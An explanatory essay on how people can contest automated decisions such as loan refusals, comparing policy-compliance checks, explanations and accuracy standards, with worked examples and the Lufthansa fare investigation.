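# Contesting Automated Decisions: Checking What an AI System Decided Against an External Policy

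## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or case, wholly or mainly on its own. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and governments to rule on benefit claims. Suppose a bank's system refuses a 52-year-old woman a ten-year loan, and the bank tells her that her age counted against her. She believes the refusal was wrong. She contests the decision when she demands that the bank either show it was entitled to refuse her or give her a different answer.

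The woman is the decision subject, the person the decision affects. The bank is the decision-maker, because it uses the system and answers for the results. The person who speaks for the bank in a dispute is its representative. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, reserve this role for people responsible for changing the algorithm, which is sensible, since an employee who can only read the result off a screen has no power to change it. They call the decision subject a "beneficiary", though in this case the bank refused her. They also include third parties with authority to audit the system, such as a regulator. The woman's appeal may lead to a local change, in her own case, while an audit may lead to a global change in how the system treats everybody.

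*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes "robo-debt", a system the Australian government used for four years to match welfare payments to tax returns and automatically raise debts against recipients. Some recipients went to the administrative appeals tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole system. The government still kept using it, and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. Many people who received a debt notice never contested it.

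### The demand and its neighbours

To contest a decision is to demand that the decision-maker show that it is permissible under a policy, and change it if it is not. A policy is a set of norms that come from law, regulation or the organisation's own rules. Each norm obliges, permits or forbids something under stated conditions. For a loan, Dignum and colleagues suggest two norms: the applicant should be of legal age, and the loan should end before the applicant retires. The woman will be 62 when a ten-year loan ends. If she is due to retire at 67, she meets both conditions, and neither supports a refusal based on her age. If she had asked for a twenty-year loan, the refusal would stand because the loan would end after she retired.

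In Dignum and colleagues' scheme, the decision subject starts a process that compels the representative to justify the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, put more of the burden on her. They define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that she can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision, and they leave it to her to detect the error. They distinguish information good enough to trigger a review from information good enough to overturn the decision outright, and require only the first, which means showing a serious possibility of error. The two positions are compatible if the woman needs to show only enough to open a review, and the bank must then show that it complied with the policy.

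A person in her position might want several other things, which are easily confused. Lyons and colleagues quote the legal scholar Michael Veale, who observes that a refused applicant cannot easily tell whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time, let alone prove illegal discrimination. Of these, only trying to prove discrimination is clearly a way of contesting the decision.

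The woman already has an explanation, meaning an account of how or why the system reached its decision. The explanation is that her age counted. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the bank was allowed to count her age in that way. To settle that, she needs a justification, meaning reasons showing that the decision is acceptable under the policy.

Recourse is advice about what to change. One well-known definition, which Lyons and colleagues cite, is the ability to alter a model's decision "through actionable input variables", and the accompanying software lists changes that would flip the result, such as paying off a credit card before applying again. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, say that a person who seeks recourse presumes the decision is right, while a person who contests it presumes it is wrong.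 For Huang and Grote, the two also differ in time, because recourse aims at a future decision and a contest at a past one. They infer that recourse needs features that people can change, whereas the features a decision-maker may not use tend to be ones that people cannot change, such as race, gender and age. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is worthless as advice, but it may be very useful as grounds for a contest. A decision-maker that gives only recourse advice could therefore withhold the fact an applicant needs to contest the decision.

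Correcting data overlaps with contesting a decision but is not the same. Banks collect public records, and Freiesleben and colleagues mention the case of a record that belongs to someone else with the applicant's name. The applicant can ask the bank just to fix the record. She contests the decision only if she also demands a new outcome, and the correction helps her only if the model would have decided differently with the correct data. In the example of the 52-year-old, the data are accurate, so she has nothing to correct.

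Finally, an operator can override the system. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long studied people who correct a system's output, from users who adjust a rating behind a recommendation to psychotherapists who record disagreement with a program's evaluation of their sessions. A loan officer who approves the woman's loan against the model's output does much the same. She gets her money, but nobody has established whether the refusal was permissible, and the next applicant of 52 faces the same system. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, makes a similar point about the legal right to contest. A qualified person who rechecks the system and confirms or changes the result without a real exchange with the applicant has intervened, but has not dealt with a contest. An applicant who merely voices an opinion of a decision has not contested it either. Sarra goes back to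 the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the step at which the parties called on witnesses to fix the terms of their dispute, and concludes that contesting requires an argued case and a judgment on it.

### What can be challenged

Dignum and colleagues treat the system as a black box that outsiders can observe only through its inputs and outputs, and they make the same assumption about the organisation that uses it. An appeal can therefore challenge only three things.

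- **The input.** The applicant may dispute whether the data were accurate or relevant. The bank's file lists her as unemployed, and she produces her employment record.
- **The algorithm.** Here the complaint concerns the system's general behaviour: its fairness, accuracy or consistency, or its fit with the policy. An applicant may object that the model marks down everyone who lives in a neighbourhood with high default rates.
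- **The output.** The applicant may accept the data and have no quarrel with the system in general, and still hold that this result is wrong. The 52-year-old's loan would end five years before her retirement, so the age rule gives the bank no reason to refuse her.

An appeal under this scheme also names the representative, the decision subject, the context and the basis of the challenge. These bases can overlap. The complaint about the neighbourhood could equally be a challenge to the input, arguing that an address is irrelevant to credit, and an applicant would do well to plead both.

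Some targets are also harder to contest than others. An applicant can check her own employment record, but she can learn little from one refusal about how a model treats thousands of other people. Lyons and colleagues studied organisations' responses to an Australian government proposal that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Many organisations wanted people to be able to challenge more, including training data, decision rules and the part played by human staff, and Microsoft submitted that the right thing to contest was the whole AI system. Several acknowledged that individuals would struggle to contest a system's design, so some wanted class actions, or a right for lawyers and public bodies to contest on someone's behalf.

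### Competing definitions

Writers who agree on the loan case may still mean different things by "contestability". Some mean a review after the decision. Of the 116 published submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 that used words such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress". Most of the 65 described an appeal process like those that already exist for human decisions, with internal complaints procedures, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. This is more the submitters' view than that of Lyons and colleagues, who regard contesting as the last line of defence and would rather see systems designed lawfully from the start. The sample includes many universities and companies but few of the people whom automated decisions harm most.

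The appeal model covers matters that more technical definitions tend to omit: who conducts the review, what it costs, how people find out about it, and whether a successful appeal brings compensation or only a new decision. Its weakness is that a decision is reviewed only if somebody complains. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), by Lyons and colleagues, describes a survey of 519 social media users about content removal, in which 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how to or expected no reply. Content moderation differs greatly from lending, but there is little reason to think that refused borrowers are better informed.

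A different school makes contestability a quality of the system itself. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that the means of contesting a decision must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life and never an afterthought. Almada would bring a representative sample of the people concerned into the design process, to catch problems before they harm anyone. Later design research extended the idea to the whole period of a system's operation, so that users can correct errors and record disagreements as they go. What this approach adds is the chance to object early, before the bank has refused a single applicant. It can also become very wide. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability as a property that lets stakeholders challenge, scrutinise and influence either present outcomes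 or future decision-making. They count recourse as only a part of it, and include both transparent systems with contestation built in and opaque ones that people must challenge from outside through audits and appeals. Their scoring scheme rates a system on eight properties, among them traceability, safeguards against retaliation and ease of contesting. None of the eight measures whether the system's decisions comply with a stated policy. Huang and Grote object to broad definitions for another reason: the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one refused person needs. (They use "justification" for the defence of the model as a whole, where Dignum and colleagues use it for the defence of a decision.)

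The policy check is narrower and more exact. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) defines the purpose of a contest as finding out, after the event, whether the decision-maker followed the relevant rules in one particular decision. It proposes that each system come with a compliance contract, a formal version of the policy, and that a contest be treated as a request to verify the decision against that contract. Dignum and colleagues keep this core idea but accept that contestability is also a quality of the system. Because the standard exists before the dispute begins, the question of whether a decision was allowed can have a definite answer. The check does not by itself provide a remedy or help people who cannot manage an appeal. It also does not assess whether the policy is a good one, so a decision that follows an unjust rule will still pass.

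Freiesleben and colleagues define the grounds for contesting a decision by what the decision-maker is trying to find out, rather than by an outside policy. In a lending decision, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The correct decision is then *d\** = *y*, so she has grounds to contest a refusal if she would have repaid. Since nobody can observe *y* in advance, they add a second standard. The bank should lend whenever *p*(*x*), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features *x*, exceeds a threshold τ that the bank has chosen, and she may also contest a decision that departs from this rule. Both standards are the bank's own, so it cannot easily reject them, which is useful if, as Freiesleben and colleagues expect, most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court.

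A person who contests a decision under a policy is asking whether the policy permitted it, which is a separate question from whether the decision was accurate. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to someone who would have defaulted still violates the policy if it used her age in a way the policy forbids. It may also refuse someone who would have repaid without violating the policy.

The policy-check proposal has developed in stages, mostly as theory. In 2019 Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum described a "glass box", a monitor around an opaque system that checks whether its inputs and outputs comply with chosen values. The 2020 paper turned monitoring into a procedure for contested decisions. In 2021 Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Juan Carlos Nieves proposed questioning a black box through a dialogue to assess whether it complies with social norms. In 2024 Loizos Michael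 formalized the approach further, and he and Christodoulos Ioannou built a prototype arbitrator, a program that decides which side wins a dispute. Dignum and colleagues combined these pieces into one framework in 2025. Their paper appeared in a conference track for "blue sky ideas", and they call for empirical validation but provide none.

### The check as oversight

Checking a decision against a policy is a form of oversight because a person or program outside the system applies a standard that the system did not set. Developers train a credit model to predict repayment and judge it by how well it predicts. A model could score well on that measure while refusing 52-year-old applicants on a ground that the policy prohibits, and its score would not reveal this. The checker looks for such refusals by comparing the model's decisions with the policy.

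The standard can be external to the system without being external to the bank. Under the procedure of Aler Tubella and colleagues, the organisation's own developers and lawyers work out the norms, preferably with a regulator's approval. The reviewer, too, may work inside the bank, in its complaints department, or outside it, in a tribunal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a stricter test: people must be able to get an impartial reconsideration, the provider must have no discretion over the reviewers' jurisdiction, and the reviewers must have an irrevocable right to see the record. A bank employee who compares the woman's refusal with the bank's own age rule is overseeing the system but, by this stricter test, is not yet overseeing the bank.

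## Why an explanation does not settle a contest

The bank has told the 52-year-old that her age counted against her. She can accept this explanation completely and still contest the refusal.

1. An explanation is an account of how a decision came about.
2. A contest asks whether the decision was permissible.
3. Whether it was permissible depends on a standard outside the system.
4. An explanation alone therefore cannot answer a contest.

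Aler Tubella and colleagues argued in 2020 that methods for explaining AI systems describe a model's logic or the factors behind one decision, but not whether the decision followed the relevant rules. Somebody still has to compare the explanation with the rules, and a vague or inaccurate explanation leaves much open to dispute.

According to Dignum and colleagues, an explanation that cites the applicant's age may help her understand a refusal, but it is not a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. Under their rule, a loan should end before the applicant retires. Suppose a bank refuses two 52-year-olds, one who asked for a ten-year loan and one who asked for a twenty-year loan, and truthfully tells each that her age counted. The rule supports only the refusal of the twenty-year loan. The explanation is true of both refusals, so nobody can tell from it which one the rule supports.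 To find out, one has to check each loan's end date against the rule.

The bank could add that it refused because the loan would run past her retirement. That seems to settle the matter only for a listener who already accepts a rule against such loans. Dignum and colleagues grant that the same facts can both explain and justify, and that words like "because" and "therefore" are used for both. Without the retirement rule, the bank's fuller answer still only describes what happened.

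The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which needs some care because norms differ in what they are about. The retirement rule concerns the application and the outcome, so a checker can apply it without knowing anything about the model. A rule that race must not affect the decision concerns how the decision was made, so a checker needs something very like an explanation as evidence. This rule still comes from outside the system, so the conclusion that an explanation is not enough holds, but explanations still matter.

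Some philosophers come close to taking that step. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone actually acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An effective explanation requires motivating reasons, which they think algorithms that approximate a black box after the fact cannot supply. A justification requires only normative reasons, so they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, apply a similar idea to contesting. They think that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than openness about an algorithm's inner workings does. That works well for the retirement rule but less well for the rule about race, because there may be good reasons to refuse an applicant,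 such as a low income, even when the system actually refused her because of her race.

### Contesting what one does not understand

An explanation may be necessary for contesting a decision without being sufficient. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation and design. One expert said, "We cannot contest [if] we don't know what is used". Another said that describing how a system works does not establish that "the decision is correct, accurate, and legit".

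The interviewees sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest decisions, and discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect fraud. Schmude and colleagues use their answers to distinguish descriptive explainability, which covers how a system works technically, from normative explainability, which covers the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use. They argue that only normative explainability gives people a basis for contesting a decision. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) also argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system. One expert also saw a benefit for institutions, because people who can tell that an unwelcome decision is acceptable have less reason to appeal just to cause delay.

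These views come from specialists, some of whom the researchers found through their own networks. They had to imagine being a benefit claimant flagged for fraud. Research with decision subjects points to wider needs. According to *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), they want help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who is responsible. A better explanation of the model would meet only some of these needs.

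Whether an explanation is necessary depends on the stage of the dispute and on what went wrong. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that people need a good explanation to judge whether to contest a decision. Once they have contested it, a checker can apply the retirement rule whether or not the applicant understands the model. Even before that, seeing the data the decision relied on may help an applicant more than an explanation. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation would alert her to the error only if it mentioned that ratio and the limit she had to meet. If the bank showed her the figures on file, she could spot the mistake herself.

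In another of their cases, by contrast, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, runs a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. He needs the explanation to see that the model's reasoning does not fit him, but he also needs to know a fair amount about iron, anaemia and his own condition. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) similarly designed an interface to help social counselors understand and contest the output of a system that detects welfare fraud.

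### Reasons that persuade and reasons that are true

If a contest calls for a justification, the policy approach looks for it in the policy. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish explaining from justifying in much the same way but define justification differently. In their loan example, the bank explains its refusal by telling the applicant that her income is below the level needed to cover the instalments. She may well ask who chose that level, and why. The bank justifies the refusal when it adds that its credit policy follows statistical models and regulatory guidelines and exists to keep borrowers out of financial danger, and that it will reconsider if her income changes.

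This justification appeals to a policy, but Tajouri and colleagues say a justification need not refer to an external norm. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, they hold that it must offer reasons the affected person could find reasonable. A decision-maker might cite the scientific quality of its method, a legal or moral norm, or values the applicant shares. The two sides might also exchange arguments, which Tajouri and colleagues consider the most promising approach when interests diverge.

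The main case is university admission in France, where a national platform, Parcoursup, matches school-leavers to places. Its designers consider it fully lawful. Most rejected applicants do not dispute that, but object that good pupils deserve a place on the course they want. About 23,000 a year appeal to the regional education authorities. A check against the law would uphold many of these rejections and persuade hardly anyone. This is a real drawback of the policy approach but not an error in it, because checking whether a decision complied with the rules is a different task from persuading the person it disappointed.

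Persuasion is also a risky test, as Tajouri and colleagues recognise. They describe an employer whose system rejects everyone living outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The employer says it hires locally to support the community, but its real motive may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. They also report, from a 2024 book on appeals against the French system, that regulations forbid selecting master's students by grades, but that the director of one law programme said it selected by grades in practice. The platform's justification for rejecting candidates is that they were rated "satisfactory" while those admitted were rated "excellent". A candidate might accept such a reason even though it hides a breach of the rules. Someone checking the decision against the policy therefore has to examine how the selection was actually made, not only the stated reason.

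### A standard of accuracy

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about explanations by a different route. They ask what it would take to show that a decision was mistaken by the decision-maker's own lights. A decision is *normatively correct* when it equals *y*, so that the bank lends to those who would repay and refuses those who would not. "Normative" here refers to the aim the bank has set itself, with no suggestion that the aim is morally right. A decision is *epistemically correct* when it follows the bank's threshold rule for the true probability of repayment, *p*(*x*):

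*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The bank does not know *p*. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and whatever features its files contain, *x̃*, which may be wrong. Its actual decision is

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A small invented case from their appendix shows the differences. Each applicant has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The bank should lend to everyone above the threshold of 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2*x* for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the others. Two applicants count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart.

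Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which something may be wrong. The applicants in the table all face this model.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant would have done | At 0.2 the model refuses an applicant who is one of the one in five there who would repay |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her features warrant | At 0.8 the model estimates 0.4 and refuses, although the true probability is 0.8 |
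| Somewhere contestability | Some similar applicant gets an epistemically incorrect decision | At 0.2 the refusal is epistemically correct, but at 0.26 the model wrongly approves |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is off for some similar applicant | At 0.6 the model rightly approves, but estimates 0.8 instead of 0.6 |

If the data are accurate, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and a somewhere contestable decision comes from a model that is inaccurate somewhere, but the reverse does not hold. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a mistake about a neighbour is a weak reason to overturn a decision about the applicant.

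### What explanation methods reveal

Researchers often hope that explanations will expose errors by contradicting common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular explanation methods, pairing each with an intuition that might reveal a problem. They assume in each method's favour that the intuition is correct.

A counterfactual explanation gives a similar set of features that would have led to a different decision. This can clash with the intuition that similar people should get the same answer. In one demonstration, a decision tree trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers, refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a refusal into an approval. But this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it may be the approval. In the invented case, the applicant at 0.2 can point to someone at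 0.26 whom the model approves, but the bank should have refused them both. (The paper uses 0.25 instead of 0.26, but the estimate there is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold.) The intuition can also be wrong, since a bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to an applicant's data, records how the model responds, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights indicate which features raise or lower the model's estimate near her. These weights can contradict intuition about the direction in which a feature should move the estimate. For the same German borrower, LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight, which suggests that people who ask for more are safer borrowers. In the invented case, the model's estimate for an applicant at 0.6 falls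 as *x* rises, while the true probability rises. The estimates around her are wrong, but the model correctly approves her and everyone similar to her. A LIME weight that contradicts intuition therefore shows only that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere, and only if the linear formula fits the model closely enough.

An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision to similar cases. It can clash with the intuition that certain facts are enough for the opposite decision. In the invented case, an applicant at 0.55 has an Anchor covering the whole range in which the model approves. A correct rule would refuse everyone below 0.5, so the model makes errors where the two overlap, such as approving someone at 0.49. Its approval of the applicant at 0.55 is still correct.

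This last counterexample is less convincing than the others, because the applicant at 0.55 does not meet the rule's conditions. If her circumstances were sufficient for approval under a correct rule and the model refused her, the refusal would be wrong. She could prove it without an Anchor, using only the rule, her data and the decision, which is close to what a policy check does. The general finding still holds for counterfactuals and LIME, because these methods describe the model, while the question is whether she would repay.

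The German example is limited evidence, although the theorems do not depend on it. The decision tree judged 68 per cent of applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70 per cent. The researchers chose the tree as an example of a model that overfits, and a competent bank's model should produce fewer absurd results.

### Evidence that might reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can warrant reversing a decision. The simplest is **incorrect data**. If the applicant proves that her true features are *x*, not *x̃*, and the model would decide differently on *x*, the bank can defend its refusal only by rejecting its own model's decision. To check whether the decision would change, she needs to see her data and try alternative values in the model, which they call "what-if" access.

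**Predictive multiplicity** is disagreement among models that are equally good. Developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random seed that starts the process. Other choices would have produced other models, with about the same accuracy overall but different answers for particular people. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If approval is correct, 60 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random had at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares:

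P(*d̂* ≠ *d*) ≥ min{P(*d̂* = 1), P(*d̂* = 0)}.

The result assumes accurate data, and using it in a dispute assumes that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It is also weaker evidence about a particular refusal than it may appear. The 40 per cent describes the process of picking a model, before anyone knows what that model decided. If refusal was correct, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that approved her, and the bank's refusal was not a mistake. The bound also does not depend on which decision most models reach. It is 10 per cent both for a refused applicant whom 90 models would approve and for one whom 90 would refuse, although the first plainly has the better complaint. Multiplicity looks like a strong reason to reopen a decision, and in Huang and Grote's terms it should easily meet the standard for triggering a review, but it is harder to see how it could justify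 reversal without further evidence.

**Overruling evidence** consists of facts that were not among the model's inputs. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a detection system might produce her drafts and notes. In the loan case, let *e* be some new fact, such as a signed employment contract. It overrules the refusal if the probability of repayment given *x* alone is at or below τ, but the probability given both *x* and *e* is above it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. That supports listening to the applicant, though it does not guarantee a better decision in her case. The bank usually has no model that includes *e*, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and the two sides end up negotiating. Some mistakes cannot be corrected by any evidence available at the time, such as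 refusing a poor credit risk who later wins the lottery.

The researchers acknowledge that their proposals would burden banks, which would have to train and vet extra models, risk exposing trade secrets, and answer whatever applicants send in. They reply that a decision-maker that cannot support contests properly should perhaps not automate the decision, and that European data protection law arguably already entitles people to this evidence. They have not tried the scheme on actual disputes.

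### Where the two standards part

All of this judges the bank by its own principles, whereas the policy approach uses a standard that may come from outside the bank. A decision can therefore follow the bank's principles and violate the policy, or the reverse. Suppose the bank lends when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.9, and the policy contains the retirement rule but forbids any other use of age.

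The bank refuses the 52-year-old her ten-year loan. The model correctly estimates that, given everything about her, including her age, her probability of repaying is 0.88. If she were 42, it would be 0.93. Suppose also that she would have defaulted. The refusal is then both epistemically and normatively correct, and none of the three kinds of evidence ought to overturn it. It is still impermissible under the policy, because the bank refused her on account of her age although her loan would end five years before she retires.

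Now suppose she wants a twenty-year loan and has a generous private pension that the model ignored. With the pension, the probability that she will repay is 0.95. The bank should reverse its refusal under the standard of Freiesleben and colleagues, but not under the policy, because the loan would outlast her working life.

The formal definitions don't include the retirement rule, because the correct decision under them depends only on repayment and the threshold. This holds even if, as the bank might object, the rule is also one of its own principles. Adding rules to the definitions would narrow the gap where a bank had written its own policy, but the gap would remain wherever the law imposes a norm that the bank doesn't want.

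Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections, including the objection that data may reflect past discrimination, but accept that people can contest decisions on those grounds as well. They also criticise an earlier norm-based framework by Henin and Le Métayer as hard to put into practice, because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the strength of arguments. The criticism is fair and applies in part to any policy check. But accuracy is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the true probability *p*(*x*), whereas a clerk can compare the end date of a loan with a retirement date. The bank also chooses τ, and could make almost every refusal epistemically correct by raising it to 0.99.

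The policy standard also changes what an explanation can prove. A counterfactual is direct evidence of how the model used a particular feature, though it is poor evidence of whether someone would repay. If the policy forbids using race, and the model would have offered an applicant an interview had he been white with everything else unchanged, Huang and Grote think this alone may be enough for him to contest the rejection. The explanation supports his case because a norm outside the model forbids using race.

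Contesting a decision can require more than an explanation of it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose system factored in a personality test. To contest his rejections, he needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score but did not affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second claim.

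The right counterfactual is hard to get, because many are true of any one decision and a decision-maker could disclose only the harmless ones, telling Behm, for example, that more work experience would have got him the job. Checking one forbidden feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. With two such features there are three changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own questions to the model, much like what-if access. They would limit the number of questions, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it, so an applicant may run out before finding the question that would have proved discrimination.

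## How a policy becomes something a decision can be checked against

Under the retirement rule, a loan should end before the applicant retires. Somebody has to decide what "retires" means before a checker can apply this rule. Suppose the 52-year-old who wants a twenty-year loan is self-employed and plans to work until she is 75. If "retires" means reaching the age at which people can draw a state pension, the bank may refuse her. If it means actually stopping work, the rule gives the bank no reason to refuse.

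### Who writes the policy

An external policy must at least be outside the model. The bank's developers could write the retirement rule as a separate program, and it would catch mistaken refusals because nobody trained the model on the rule. But developers who misread the rule when they built the system will probably misread it again when they write the check. They also know the system well enough to word the check so that the system passes. Both problems are less likely if the policy comes from outside the development team, such as from the bank's lawyers. But the lawyers work for the bank, which would rather have a policy that it seldom breaks. A statute or a regulator's rule comes from outside the bank, so the bank cannot soften it.

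In practice these sources mix, because law is usually too general for a program to check. Suppose a statute lets lenders consider age where this is reasonable, and the bank interprets this with its own norm that no loan may run past the borrower's 60th birthday. Even if the 52-year-old asked for ten years instead of twenty, her loan would end when she is 62, so a checker would find a refusal permissible. The refusal would rest on an age limit the bank wrote, although the requirement of reasonableness came from the legislature. A company that writes the policy for its own system can therefore pass every check honestly and still avoid much of what the law was meant to do.

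### The Glass-Box method

One way to limit this danger is to do the translation in the open, so that others can see each choice and object to it. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose a two-stage method in *Governance by Glass-Box*. In the interpretation stage, people turn values such as fairness into norms, and then into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they check whether the system meets those requirements by monitoring it, simulating it or proving facts about it. The requirements form a transparent box around an opaque system, so nobody needs to look inside the system.

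Two relations connect the levels. The first, which goes back to the philosopher John Searle, has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, from the customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has might count as respecting privacy in a mortgage application. The second, "for the sake of", connects a technical requirement to the norm or value behind it. The bank's system accepts only certain data fields for the sake of privacy. Someone can trace privacy down to a list of fields, or trace a puzzling restriction on the data back up to the reason for it.

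The main example is a system that decides on mortgages. Fairness between the bank and the customer might yield two norms:

- The bank should grant a mortgage that is less than 70 per cent of the property's execution value, because if the customer stops paying it can sell the property and recover its money.
- The bank should grant a mortgage whose monthly payments are less than 30 per cent of the customer's expected income, because she can afford it.

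Aler Tubella and colleagues want anyone to be able to see which figures the bank chose and which idea of fairness those figures serve. They don't claim that the figures themselves are especially good.

Even two norms this plain can leave it unclear whether an applicant must meet both or only one. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month might want to borrow 120,000 against a property with an execution value of 200,000, and repay 1,500 a month. The loan is 60 per cent of the property's value, which is low enough, but the payments are 37.5 per cent of her income, which is too high. The bank must lend to her if meeting either condition is sufficient, but may refuse if she has to meet both. Read literally, each norm is sufficient alone, which is generous to borrowers and probably not what a bank would intend. Under this method, whoever writes the norms has to address the question, because they must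 join the norms with an "and" or an "or".

The norms forbid the bank to refuse an applicant who is under the limits, but they don't forbid it to lend to someone over them. A customer with a very high income may have plenty left after spending 40 per cent of it on a mortgage.

Fairness between customers is harder to express. The example norm requires the same decision for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month, on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Taken strictly, this rules out any cut-off based on income. If three customers of the same age earn $3,000, $3,090 and $3,180, the bank must treat the lowest earner like the middle one and the middle one like the highest. With enough customers, the chain reaches from the poorest to the richest, and the bank must give them all the same answer. Aler Tubella and colleagues have a different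 worry, that the choice of what makes customers similar can itself introduce bias. For example, a bank that looks at income over the next ten years, rather than just the next year, favours people with permanent jobs.

Comparing each decision with every earlier one would also be slow. A norm is useful for checking only if a machine can test it with an acceptable amount of computation, and some norms that are easy to design for are hard to monitor. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that new ones tend to resemble them, but it is much harder to verify that no decision ever departs from similar cases by more than a set percentage.

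### The Lufthansa case

The compliance contract of 2020 adapts this method to contested decisions, using a real dispute about airline fares as its example. In October 2017 the insolvent airline Air Berlin stopped flying, which left Lufthansa with a monopoly on some German domestic routes for a few months. Passengers complained about the fares, and the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, began a preliminary investigation. It compared the prices of 412 flights on the 13 busiest domestic routes with those of identical flights a year earlier. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Lufthansa tickets 25-30 per cent more expensive after Air Berlin insolvency* (2018), fares had risen by 25 to 30 per cent on average, and by much more in individual cases.

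The authority called the increase considerable but decided it did not justify opening an abuse proceeding. EasyJet had entered the market quickly, and on the routes it served, prices had fallen back to about their old level by February 2018. The loss of Air Berlin's seats would also have pushed prices up in a competitive market.

AirlineGeeks' *Germany's Cartel Office Eyes Lufthansa Fares After Air Berlin Shut Down* reported that Lufthansa defended itself partly by saying that its booking system was fully automated, with 26 price categories, and that it had not altered prices by hand to benefit from Air Berlin's insolvency. The authority considered it irrelevant whether an algorithm or a person had raised the fares. Its investigators also found that airlines set the parameters for each flight separately and enter unexpected events manually, so pricing was less automated than Lufthansa had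 suggested.

Aler Tubella and colleagues give a somewhat different account in the 2020 paper. They write that prices rose by "up to 30%", which turns the authority's average into a maximum. They also write that Lufthansa cleared itself by demonstrating that only its more expensive booking tiers were available, because the cheaper ones were filling up, and that the price range of each tier was comparable to previous years. They treat these two points as requirements the authority had set. The paper cites a separate document of the same date, the Bundeskartellamt's *No proceeding against Lufthansa for abusive pricing* (2018), but the authority's announcement mentions neither point and gives reasons concerning competition and capacity instead. The example still illustrates how to make a compliance contract, but it is weak evidence that the resulting norms capture what the law required of Lufthansa.

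### Making the contract

In the first step, *elicitation*, the company's developers and lawyers list the laws and standards that apply to the system. They don't try to write norms yet. For airline pricing, the list includes competition law, consumer protection and rules against discrimination.

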